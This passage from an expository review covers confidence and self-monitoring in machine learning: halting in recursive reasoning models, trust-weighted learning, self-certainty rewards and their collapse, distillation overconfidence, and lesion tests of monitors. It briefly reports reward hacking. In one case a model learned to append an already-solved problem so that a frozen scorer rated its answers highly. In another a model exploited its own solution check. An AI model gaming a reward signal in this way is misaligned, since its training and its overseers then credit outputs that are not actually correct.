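The margin predicted errors better than EpiArb's signal did on the questions used for tuning (AUROC 0.893 against 0.841). But on the first test set, EpiArb's signal better predicted which handovers would correct a wrong answer (0.957 against 0.903). The comparisons used different question sets, so they don't match exactly, but they illustrate why a handover signal needs its own test. On three public question sets where the errors came mostly from faulty reasoning, EpiArb did no better than the margin, probably because there was no overlooked clause for the heads to find.

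A plain threshold can reduce accuracy when the next model is weaker. In a test on phishing emails, the fast model was right 76.2% of the time and the slow one 52.5%. Handing over the 20% of cases with the smallest margin reduced accuracy to 74.8%, while choosing the cases by EpiArb's conflict signal gave 76.7%. A predictor that used the fast model's hidden states, and was trained on cases on which both models had run, reached 80.3%. Jitkrittum and colleagues recommend a similar approach. But on the first 240 generated questions, which differed from its training cases, the same kind of predictor performed only as well as the margin.

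### Learning when to stop

A network can also hand a case to itself by running again on its own intermediate result. It should do this only if another pass is worth the computation.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of this kind, HRM, with 27 million parameters. It solves Sudokus, mazes and the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, a test that requires working out a rule from two or three examples. In each cycle, HRM's fast module updates its state twice, and then its slow module updates once. One pass consists of two cycles. The network produces a complete answer after every pass and can make up to 16 passes.

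A small output on the slow module estimates two values after each pass, one for stopping and one for continuing. Their training targets are

- stop: 1 if the current answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong
- continue: the larger of the two values that the network estimates after the next pass

Suppose the estimates after pass 3 are 0.30 for stopping and 0.75 for continuing, so the network continues. After pass 4 they are 0.80 and 0.78, so it stops. Training then moves the earlier estimate for continuing from 0.75 towards 0.80. This method, called Q-learning, lets the network learn the value of continuing without trying every possible number of passes. During training, HRM sometimes has to continue for a random number of passes, so it also learns what happens if it doesn't stop early.

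These targets include no penalty for an extra pass. If extra passes never turned a right answer into a wrong one, continuing would always be worth at least as much as stopping, and the network would stop early only when its estimates for the two were nearly equal and the one for stopping happened to be higher. To follow the handover rule, an engineer would subtract a penalty for the extra pass from the target for continuing.

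Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified both the network and its halting signal. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has one two-layer network instead of two four-layer ones, and it estimates only the probability q that its current answer is right. Training minimises

loss = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. TRM stops when q exceeds 0.5. This is ordinary confidence with a threshold, and it saves the second run through the network that HRM needs during training to estimate the value of continuing.

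The table gives accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, which has 1,000 hard puzzles for training and 423,000 for testing.

| Model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with HRM's halting signal | 86.1% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with learning limited to the last two updates, as in HRM | 56.5% |

Dropping the value of continuing did no harm here. But a plain threshold wastes passes on a puzzle that the network will never solve, because q stays low and the network uses all 16. Similarly, the robot would send the dark image to a server that can barely read it.

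Both models stop early only during training, so their scores are little evidence of whether they stop at the right time. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM runs all 16 passes in tests. In training it averages fewer than two passes per Sudoku, which leaves time for more puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a modified HRM that also stops early in tests, but *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) again switches early stopping off for its main comparison of such networks.

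A good stopping signal could help when running a trained network. HRM's training method assumes that its internal state eventually settles, so that further passes don't change the answer. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell, and traced the failure to this assumption breaking down. If the state keeps changing after the network has found the answer, more passes could lose it. They also found that answers don't improve evenly from pass to pass, so a rule that stopped as soon as progress paused might stop too early.

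### How much the hierarchy contributes

Wang and colleagues modelled HRM's fast and slow modules on levels of processing in the brain and credited this design for HRM's results. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI test, examined the claim in August 2025. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, it reported that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from the first version of the test, compared with about 41% on public ones, and 2% on the harder second version.

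The analysts then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM. HRM does more computation per pass, which may explain part of the difference.

Repeated passes mattered much more. Allowing a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using them in training. Even when limited to one pass in the test, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass. Learned stopping changed the score by only a few points compared with always training for 16 passes.

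Jolicoeur-Martineau's results also suggest this, since using separate fast and slow networks made TRM worse on Sudoku. The paper also gives a simpler interpretation of the two modules, in which the slow module's state encodes the current answer and the fast module's state holds working notes that help improve it. On this interpretation, both modules work on the puzzle. The only part of HRM that assesses another part is the small output that estimates whether to stop.

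## When a system's own confidence trains it

If a system uses confidence only to decide whether to hand over a case or make an extra pass, a wrong estimate affects only the current output. If it also uses confidence in training, a wrong estimate affects later outputs too, because training changes a module's connections. Confidence can determine which module learns from an experience, how much it learns, or which outputs are rewarded. Rewarding confidence is the riskiest of these uses, because a confident mistake then gets the same reward as a confident correct answer.

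### Choosing which module learns

After an error, a system with several modules has to decide which of them should change. In responsibility-gated learning, which the mixture of experts uses, it multiplies each module's learning step by that module's responsibility:

change in module m = η × rₘ × (correction for module m's error)

η is the learning rate, which scales every learning step, and rₘ is the responsibility. In the earlier example of the robot with a heavy parcel, the module for driving empty predicted 1.0 metres per second, the wheel sensors measured 0.72, and the module's responsibility was 0.12. If η is 0.5, the module's prediction moves only from 1.0 to 0.98. Without the responsibilities it would move to 0.86, and the robot would misjudge its speed the next time it drove without a parcel.

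Gating can also entrench an early advantage that arose by chance. A module that happens to get most of the training at first improves and so gets even more responsibility, while the others stay inaccurate. In the robot, the wheel sensors limit this problem because they measure the speed regardless of what the modules predict.

In *Evolving Self-Supervised Neural Networks*, Le (2019) let one module train another directly. Twenty simulated agents moved around a square world that contained food and poison. Each agent had an action module, which chose its movements, and a reinforcement module of the same size with the same inputs. After every step, the action module adjusted its connections to bring its output closer to the reinforcement module's output. The reinforcement module's connections changed only between generations, through an evolutionary procedure that favoured agents that had eaten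 more food.

Le compared these agents with others that evolved but couldn't teach themselves, and with others that taught themselves but started every generation with random connections. The agents that both evolved and taught themselves did best on all four maps. Each piece of food added one unit of energy, and each piece of poison removed one. On the two hardest maps, the agents that only evolved ate nothing, and those that only taught themselves had an average energy close to zero.

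A reinforcement module with random connections provides no useful training signal. Evolution made the signal useful by selecting agents for how much food they ate, which depends on the world as well as on the modules. But part of the benefit may have come from variety alone, since an agent whose connections change during its life is less likely to repeat one useless movement for 5,000 steps. Le didn't test agents whose connections changed at random.

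### Choosing which experiences to learn from

Feedback can be wrong too. Suppose the robot is learning how long it takes to travel through two corridors. The east corridor takes 60 seconds and the west corridor takes 50, but a faulty door sensor adds 20 seconds to every trip through the west one. After a few trips, the robot's estimate for the west corridor is close to 70 seconds. The measurements are consistent, so the robot's confidence is high. It stops using the west corridor, so it gets no new measurements there, even after someone repairs the sensor.

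Many methods for robust learning limit how far a single experience can move an estimate. This protects against rare, extreme errors but not against a consistent one. If the robot started from the correct estimate of 50 seconds and could change it by at most 1 second per trip, the estimate would still pass 60 seconds after 11 trips, and the robot would abandon the faster corridor.

In January 2026, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, proposed a framework for such cases called Monitor-Trust-Regulator. They assume that each experience has a hidden reliability, that a single bad experience can look just like a good one, and that the learner's actions affect what it experiences next. They tested the framework with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and makes those that bring more reward more likely. It has three parts:

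- The monitor looks at the last 50 updates. It measures how much the learner's choice of actions has changed, how consistently it has preferred the same action, and how much the entropy of its choices has varied.
- The trust estimator sorts experiences into two clusters by these measurements, and repeats this every 1,000 steps. An experience's trust, w, is the probability that it belongs to the more stable cluster.
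- The regulator multiplies the learning step for that experience by w.

The full update is

θ ← θ − η × w × ∇L

where θ stands for the learner's connections and ∇L is the gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of an ordinary learning step. With a trust of 0.2, an experience has a fifth of its usual effect. Trust changes more slowly than the learner, so one surprising reward has little influence on it, and it can recover later because the system never discards an experience completely.

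The monitor never compares feedback with the truth. It relies on the assumption that unreliable feedback makes learning less stable, which isn't always true. The faulty door sensor would produce a steady preference for the east corridor, which would probably lead to high trust.

Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner and replaced 30% of its rewards with random values. Over five runs, the framework raised the average total reward from 805 to 854. The worst result rose from 383 to 634. The gain in the average is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was more than 100 with or without the framework.

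This test is also weak evidence about misleading feedback. If 30% of rewards are random regardless of what the runner does, the expected reward is 0.7 times the true reward plus a constant, so the best way of running stays the same. In a second test, the researchers corrupted rewards only in certain states, which can change which behaviour looks best. The average return rose from 1,054 to 1,914, which is better evidence for the framework. In a third test, they reversed all rewards early in training. Trust fell and then recovered, so at least some consistent errors disturb learning enough for the monitor to detect them.

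They also reported a failure called epistemic lock-in, in which a network's accuracy recovers from bad training but its confidence doesn't. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 training steps, they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. The entropy of the network's outputs fell during this mislabelled phase and stayed low even when accuracy later reached about 98%. Entropy distinguished steps in the mislabelled phase from later ones with an AUROC of 0.81.

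However, low entropy is appropriate for a network that is right 98% of the time, and entropy usually falls during training even when every label is correct. Without the entropy curve of a network trained only on correct labels, the result doesn't show that the early errors had a lasting effect. The experiment also doesn't show whether the framework would have helped, because the regulator was switched off.

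### A learner with self-doubt

The same month, *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) described a learner with a single trust value for its whole learning process. Trust rises by a small amount when learning becomes more stable and falls by a larger amount otherwise. If the amounts were 0.01 and 0.05, it would take five good updates to make up for one bad one. Low trust reduces the learning rate for every experience.

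The design measures stability by the variance of the learner's reward prediction errors. In the experiments, however, the controller used the change in return, and cut the learning rate by 15% whenever return dropped sharply. It therefore relied more on reward from the environment than on an internal signal.

To test recovery, the researchers took 23 saved versions of a trained learner and damaged each by randomly reversing some of its learning steps. They then let each continue training with and without the controller. Final return was higher with the controller in 13 cases and lower in 10, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about a third of the time. The split on recovery efficiency was 12 to 11. The controller version did better in 6 of 8 cases after moderate damage, but in only 4 of 11 after mild damage. These results don't support the paper's claim of a significant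 reduction in training failures.

The self-doubting learner probably slows down learning from good feedback along with bad. Monitor-Trust-Regulator can reduce the influence of some experiences and not others, but only if its clusters separate them correctly.

### Confidence as the reward

Developers often train language models on maths by sampling several answers to a problem and making the better-scoring ones more likely. A program usually scores each answer by comparing it with a known solution. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, removed the known solutions and used the model's own confidence as the score. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average distance of the model's next-token probabilities from a uniform distribution:

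self-certainty = −(1/(n × V)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(V × pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the vocabulary size, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary token j at position i. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a self-certainty of 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51. Training compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same problem, so it favours the answers the model is most certain about.

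The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, after training on 7,500 maths problems with different rewards. Majority voting rewards answers that match the most common answer among the samples.

| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Known solutions | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
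| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Both rewards without known solutions gave most or all of the improvement in maths. Self-certainty also improved programming, which the model hadn't practised.

Zhao and colleagues then took the score from a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. The frozen copy gave these answers high scores, and accuracy collapsed. When the score came from the current version of the model, training remained stable in this experiment, but other groups ran longer experiments and found that this stability doesn't last.

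### How sharpening works

A calculation shows how a model can improve by learning from its own confidence. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, and that the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.60 and is right on 70% of questions. Each round of training squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. After one round, the preferred answer has a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69.

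| Rounds of training | Probability of the preferred answer | Sampled answers that are right | Preferred answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 54% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 58% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 63% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 68% | 70% |

The model's accuracy improves because it samples its preferred answer more often, and that answer is usually right. But it hasn't learned the answers to any new questions, and always choosing its preferred answer would have given 70% accuracy from the start. Calibration improves at first, as confidence rises from 60% to 69%, close to the 70% of preferred answers that are right. Confidence then keeps rising towards 100%, while the preferred answers are still right 70% of the time.

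Sharpening can also remove the disagreement between samples that showed where the model was weak. Suppose the preferred answer starts with a probability of 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones. Ten samples all give the preferred answer on about 35% of the easy questions but on fewer than 1% of the hard ones, so disagreement helps to identify the hard questions. After four rounds of sharpening, all ten samples agree on more than 98% of both kinds.

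He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, showed that many rewards based on a model's own certainty work by sharpening. For the majority vote, the best possible result of one round is

new p = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

where p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, three rounds take p from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. The squaring rule follows from the same kind of calculation if the reward is the logarithm of an answer's probability and β is 1. He and colleagues proved that p approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more probable. The proof applies whether that answer is right or wrong.

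They also trained a small model separately on each of 25 maths problems. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its existing answer. Training corrected two of the other three answers and turned the third from right to wrong.

### When the gains reverse

Sharpening explains why improvement stops. Accuracy never falls in the two-answer example, but it often does in real training. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards. Most models improved for about 20 updates and then declined, some to below their starting level.

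Much of the early gain came from presentation. The researchers checked one model's answers to 500 maths problems and counted an answer as properly formatted if the marking program could find it. The number that were both right and properly formatted rose from 260 to 288 after 20 updates, but the total number of right answers, in any format, went from 291 to 289. After 40 updates the total had fallen to 261. (The paper gives this last figure as 235, but its own breakdown shows 261 right and 235 wrong.)

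Zhang and colleagues suggest that the later decline comes from less reconsideration. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a point where a model questions its previous step, became rarer during training. The evidence is only a correlation, but it fits a reward for confidence, because a model is usually uncertain about what comes next at such points. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little. They started with lower entropy, which left less to sharpen, and they probably made fewer formatting errors. But a model with extensive maths training kept improving throughout.

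He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five different rewards. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates. Rewarding the product of all token probabilities favoured very short answers, since every extra token lowers the product. Rewarding low average entropy favoured repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested whether wrong labels cause the collapse. It reports that majority-vote labels became less accurate before performance dropped sharply, and that performance stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong labels from training. This is stronger evidence than the correlation with "but" and "wait", because the researchers changed the suspected cause. However, removing wrong labels isn't a remedy by itself, since identifying them requires the right answers.

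### Why more problems can make it worse

He and colleagues found that more training data made training with majority-vote rewards less stable, although more data usually helps. With the number of updates fixed at 600, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. The model even improved on other tests after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong.

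Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this by what the problems share. In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and a score zᵢ determines the probability of +:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The term uᵢ belongs only to problem i. The term v is common to all problems, like a general preference for one answer, and λ is how strongly it affects each of them. With three samples per problem, the majority vote changes a problem's score on average in proportion to

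F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of +. At p = 0.6, F is 0.048, which favours +. At p = 0.4 it is −0.048, which favours −.

If p is 0.6 for half of the problems and 0.4 for the other half, their effects on v cancel. But suppose chance moves all of them slightly towards +. The problems with p above 0.5 then push v harder towards +, and those below 0.5 push it less hard towards −, so v moves further towards +. This continues as long as most problems are undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79. If it continues long enough, the model answers + to everything. All its samples then agree, so the reward is at its maximum, even though the model's preferred answer has flipped on half of the problems.

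Sharpening works against this, because a problem that is already certain of − is hard to shift. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training and stays undecided for longer, while v still receives training from all of them. In Ding's simulations, collapse began at roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.096/F))

problems, where 0.096 is the largest value F can take. Starting from F = 0.048, this gives about 370 problems if λ is 0.1 and about 1,500 if λ is 0.05.

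Ding then trained a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This supports the explanation, although the formula's counterpart for real networks underestimated how often they collapsed. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced didn't prevent collapse, because the network then collapsed along another shared direction.

### A student that copies its teacher's certainty

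A model can also become overconfident by learning from a teacher that has more information. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a teacher. The teacher is often the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. If each answer ends by stating a confidence, the student learns to copy the teacher's confidence too. Suppose the teacher is right 95% of the time with the solution, and the student is right 50% of the time without it. A confidence of 0.95, which is correct for the teacher, is then far too high for the student.

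In *The Illusion of Certainty* (April 2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues measured this effect and proposed a remedy. During training, the student answers each question several times without the extra information, and a program marks the answers. If 5 out of 8 are right, 0.625 replaces the confidence originally stated in the training text. The rest of the distillation stays the same. Eight attempts per question were enough, and the finished model needs only one run to give an answer and its confidence.

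The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on science questions and on tasks that require software tools. "Ranking" is the AUROC calculated without credit for ties.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, before training | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 | 0.307 |
| Science, ordinary distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 | 0.387 |
| Science, with the remedy | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 | 0.599 |
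| Tools, before training | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.324 | 0.396 |
| Tools, ordinary distillation | 67.6% | 99.6% | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| Tools, with the remedy | 70.6% | 69.9% | 0.228 | 0.555 |

Ordinary distillation made the model more accurate but left it severely overconfident. The paper's figures for this model show that the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 58.7 to 48.1 points on science and from 32.4 to 32.0 on tools, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. This contradicts the paper's statement that distillation widened the gap. Distillation most clearly damaged the ranking on tools, which scored 0.085. Ties earn nothing, so this score mostly means that the model had almost the same confidence in every answer.

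The remedy improved calibration and ranking without reducing accuracy, so a model can learn what to answer and how confident to be from different sources. It did not fully fix calibration, however. On science, the model was now underconfident by 11.8 points. On tools, average confidence almost matched accuracy, but the calibration error was 0.228 because the model was still too confident in some answers and not confident enough in others.

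### Contact with outcomes

For self-training to remain safe over a long run, the estimate that guides it must continue to depend on outcomes that the trained part doesn't produce. The wheel sensors provide such outcomes for the robot's speed predictions, the food for Le's agents, and the marking program for the distilled student. A majority vote doesn't, because it counts answers from the model being trained. Using a separate scorer isn't enough either. The frozen copy in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was separate from the model being trained, but it scored answers by how certain they looked, with no information about whether they were right.

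He and colleagues tried a reward more closely tied to correctness. They trained models on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, and rewarded each model based on its own check of its solutions. Checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding a solution. After about 200 updates, the rewards became less accurate as the model learned to exploit the check, but they then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. The smaller model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts unless it had already been trained to follow instructions. A short program could check the same arithmetic without depending on a prompt.

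Even a small number of outside checks can show when to stop training. In the two-answer example, suppose someone marks the preferred answers to 100 random questions after each round. About 70 will be right in each round, with a standard error of about 5. After the second round, the model's confidence is 0.84, which is too high for that accuracy, so training should stop or the confidence should be rescaled. Stopping still leaves 30% of the preferred answers wrong, and to correct them the model needs to learn from right answers to those questions or similar ones.

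The outcomes also have to cover cases where the module is confident. Suppose the robot's camera module trains on its own outputs and keeps only those with a confidence above 0.95. If it mistakes the poster for an open doorway with a confidence of 0.99, the image enters the training data as a doorway, and each round of training strengthens the mistake. If the laser supplies the labels instead, the same image is labelled as a wall 2 metres away. The laser beam passes through glass, so at a glass door the robot needs another source of labels, such as its bumper or a person.

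## Whether built-in monitoring makes a system more reliable

Outside checks can keep a monitor accurate, but an accurate monitor doesn't necessarily make the rest of the system more reliable. Descriptions of self-monitoring systems often run together three claims, each of which needs its own experiment:

- The system has an accurate monitor. Researchers test this by comparing the monitor's estimates with what happened, for example by calculating AUROC and calibration error.
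- The system's behaviour depends on the monitor. Researchers test this by disturbing the monitor's output, or by removing the monitor (a lesion), and checking whether behaviour changes.
- The system does better because of the monitor. Researchers test this by comparing it with a system that lacks the monitor but has the same resources, such as connections, training and computing time.

The delivery robot's recorder could log sensor disagreements accurately, but no other part of the robot used the log. A faulty monitor that stops the robot at random affects its behaviour without being accurate. Even an accurate monitor that controls the robot has no working sensor to switch to at a glass door in blinding sun.

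Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, define monitoring as metacognitive only when its result is available for later evaluation or control. But a signal can be available to the part of the system that chooses actions without affecting it, so researchers have to test directly for an effect.

### Removing a self-model

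Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, removed a monitor from small simulated agents. Each agent moved around a grid, saw one of two noisy cues, and went to one of two zones to report which it had seen. On half of the trials, it also stated its confidence. Confidence above 0.5 counted as a bet, which earned 1 point if the report was right and lost 1 if it was wrong. Lower confidence counted as opting out and scored 0.

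The agent kept information about the cue in a workspace of four memory slots. A self-model read a summary of the workspace, the network's running state and the action the agent was about to take. Its output went only to the part that produced confidence, while the part that chose actions read the workspace directly. Phua trained the agents to imitate a program that had access to the correct actions, and trained their confidence to predict whether their reports would be right.

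Phua then tested 20 trained agents with the self-model intact and with its output replaced by zeros. Task accuracy was 88.5% with the self-model and 88.2% without it. The AUROC of confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.50, because the agents gave nearly the same confidence, about 0.54, every time. Phua calls this a loss of calibration, although AUROC measures discrimination. Calibration also worsened, since 0.54 is about 34 points below the agents' accuracy.

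The AUROC of 0.92 is good evidence that the monitor was accurate. The lesion shows that the confidence reports depended on the monitor and that the choice of action didn't. However, the wiring largely guaranteed both lesion results, because the confidence part had no other input and actions never passed through the self-model. A more informative test disconnected the workspace and left the self-model in place. AUROC fell to 0.49, so the self-model's estimates had depended on what the workspace contained.

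Even a perfect monitor could have added only about 0.12 points to the average score. An agent with a constant confidence of 0.54 always bets and averages 0.882 − 0.118, or about 0.76 points. An agent that declined to bet whenever it was wrong would average about 0.88. The gain is small because the agents were usually right and could only decline to bet, not correct a report.

Agents with a self-model had a larger advantage in another of Phua's experiments, which added noise to the workspace. The accuracy of agents without a self-model dropped to 75% when the noise was only 4% as large as the signal, while agents with one stayed above 80% even when the noise was half as large as the signal. They remained robust when Phua switched the self-model off and let the action part read the workspace directly, so monitoring during the task can't explain this. Training alongside a self-model may have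 made the workspace more robust, in which case the monitor helped during training but was unnecessary afterwards.

### Monitors with no effect on decisions

Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, tested both influence and benefit. The agents lived in a circular, one-dimensional world with food, predators and a moving danger zone. At each step, an agent could move left, move right or stay. Its network had three levels that updated at fast, medium and slow speeds, and Xie added three self-monitoring modules:

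- A metacognition module produced a confidence, an uncertainty, a division of attention among the levels, and a "surprise" signal. Surprise was the error in the module's prediction of the levels' next states.
- A self-model predicted the states of all three levels five steps ahead.
- A duration module estimated how much was happening, and used this to adjust how strongly the agent favoured immediate rewards over later ones.

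In the add-on version, the modules' outputs went back into the agent as extra inputs. Xie trained 20 agents of each type from different random starting points and measured food eaten per death. After 10,000 steps in the standard world, agents with the modules averaged 0.75 and agents without them averaged 0.74. The modules also gave no significant benefit with longer training or in harder worlds.

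The outputs were almost constant. Within each agent, the standard deviation was below 0.006 for confidence and below 0.011 for the division of attention. In the agent that Xie examined most closely, the discount factor, which sets the value of later rewards, stayed between 0.99009 and 0.99027.

Xie also changed the confidence signal by 0.5 and recalculated the probabilities of the agents' actions. The KL divergence between the original and new probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical, was below 0.00001. A divergence of 0.00001 corresponds to moving a probability of 50% by about 0.2 percentage points. The agents' decisions therefore did not depend on the monitor.

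### How an auxiliary loss permits this

An auxiliary loss is an extra training target alongside the main task. In simplified form, Xie's agents minimised

total loss = task loss + 0.05 × surprise error + 0.05 × self-prediction error

The agent can reduce the task loss through its ordinary connections, and the modules can reduce the other two terms by predicting the network's states. No term in the formula gets worse if the part that chooses actions gives the modules' outputs a weight of zero, so the modules can train successfully without affecting any decision. Their outputs also come from states that the agent already has, so they add little new information.

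Training was even less likely to make the confidence output useful, because no term in the training objective compared it with whether an action succeeded. Phua's agents were trained with such a term, and their confidence was accurate. Xie's result is therefore weak evidence about whether agents of this size can learn good confidence estimates. Xie also measured the spread of confidence but not its AUROC. A small spread does not rule out good discrimination, since even tiny differences in confidence could separate successes from failures perfectly.

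### Putting the monitor in the path to action

Xie then built a version in which the signals directly affected how the agent operated. Low confidence strengthened the training bonus for trying varied actions, and high surprise made the three levels exchange information. The self-model's predictions were fed into the part that chose actions.

The table gives food per death after 50,000 steps. In the changing world, predators alternated between aggressive and passive phases, 30% of the food was poisonous but looked normal, and the agent's observations were noisy.

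| Agent | Standard world | Changing world |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| Monitoring as an add-on | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| Monitoring wired into decisions | 1.56 | 1.08 |
| Monitoring modules trained on random targets | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| No monitoring, larger network | 1.33 | 1.18 |

In the changing world, the wired-in version's average score was higher than the add-on version's by 0.62 times the typical spread among agents (d = 0.62). This difference was just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.06). The wired-in version's advantage over agents without monitoring was only 0.15 on the same scale (p = 0.67). The larger network, which had about as many connections as the wired-in version, scored slightly but not significantly higher than it (d = 0.27, p = 0.40).

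In the changing world, the larger network beat the add-on version by 0.28. The published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.01 for this difference, before any correction for the number of comparisons. In that setting, using connections for the task was probably better than using them for monitors that had no effect on decisions.

The case against built-in monitoring is weaker. Its advantage over no monitoring was 0.05 (95% interval roughly −0.16 to 0.26), so the results are compatible with either a 20% benefit or a 15% loss.

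Xie also tested each connection separately. Using only the self-model's predictions gave a score of 1.04, using only confidence gave 0.96, and using only surprise gave 0.94. The prediction connection was the most successful, but it also doubled the number of inputs to the part that chose actions, so extra capacity could explain the gain. Xie notes that feeding in random numbers instead of predictions would help settle this.

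A monitoring signal that feeds into a system's actions may also have little effect if it hardly varies. Xie multiplied the exploration bonus by 1.5 minus confidence. At a confidence of 0.47, the average in one add-on agent, the multiplier would be 1.03, which is almost the same as no adjustment.

These agents had fewer than 40,000 connections and trained for at most 50,000 steps. In a two-dimensional world, every type of agent ate less than 0.06 pieces of food per death, so they had barely learned the task. Xie didn't test the wired-in version in that world. A larger agent might have more skills to choose among and more varied failures to detect.

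### SOFAI

IBM's SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, has a separate solver to switch to when confidence is low, which Xie's agents lacked. A fast solver proposes an answer from past experience, and a metacognitive module either accepts it or calls a slow solver that reasons or searches. In Brodsky's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, Francesca Rossi of IBM explains that the process ends with the fast answer if it is plausible and the stakes are low.

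*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version that found routes across a grid while trying to avoid penalties. At first it mostly used the slow solver. After about 450 routes, the fast solver had enough experience to make most of the moves.

*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reported a fuller comparison. Its module computes trust in the fast solver as the smaller of the solver's confidence and the share of its past moves that broke no rule. If confidence is 0.9 but only 70% of past moves broke no rule, trust is 0.7. The module considers the slow solver if trust is no higher than a chosen level of risk aversion, or if the current route is going worse than usual. It then normally calls the slow solver only if the expected gain justifies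 the time.

The table shows averages over 500 routes on each of 10 grids. The fast solver chose a random move a quarter of the time. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| | Time per route | Reward | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 ms | −453 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 236 ms | −208 | 11.5 |
| SOFAI | 70 ms | −122 | 9.4 |

SOFAI was both faster and better than the slow solver here, but not in every setting. In a second set of experiments, with three forbidden moves instead of four, the slow solver alone averaged a reward of −40 and took 63 ms. SOFAI with the same kind of fast solver took 27 ms but averaged only −104. It matched the slow solver's reward only when the fast solver made no random moves. With an entirely random fast solver, SOFAI averaged −430 and saved no time.

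Raising the module's risk aversion from 0 to 1 increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34% and reduced broken rules from 1.75 to 0.94 per route. But the main comparison has no version that calls the slow solver equally often at random, so it is unclear how much the module's judgment contributes beyond the effect of mixing two solvers.

*Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) included a partial control of this kind, a fast solver that picked a stored plan at random. The table gives the number of problems solved within a time limit. In the block problems, a simulated arm rearranges blocks. In the knowledge problems, the plan must also control who knows what. For example, it might have to let one agent learn which side of a coin is up without another agent finding out.

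| | Blocks (700 problems) | Knowledge (240 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow planner alone | 586 | 149 |
| SOFAI with a random stored plan | 587 | 181 |
| Best version of SOFAI | 671 | 222 |

On the knowledge problems, the random version produced 32 of the 73 additional solutions. One reason is that SOFAI counted a plan as solving a problem if it met at least half the goals. This doesn't explain the whole gain, because the average share of goals met also rose, from 0.62 to 0.81. On the blocks, almost all of the gain required a good fast solver, a language model trained on planning. Fabiano and colleagues didn't report that model's score without the metacognitive module, so its own skill may account for most of the improvement.

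### When the monitor is an exact checker

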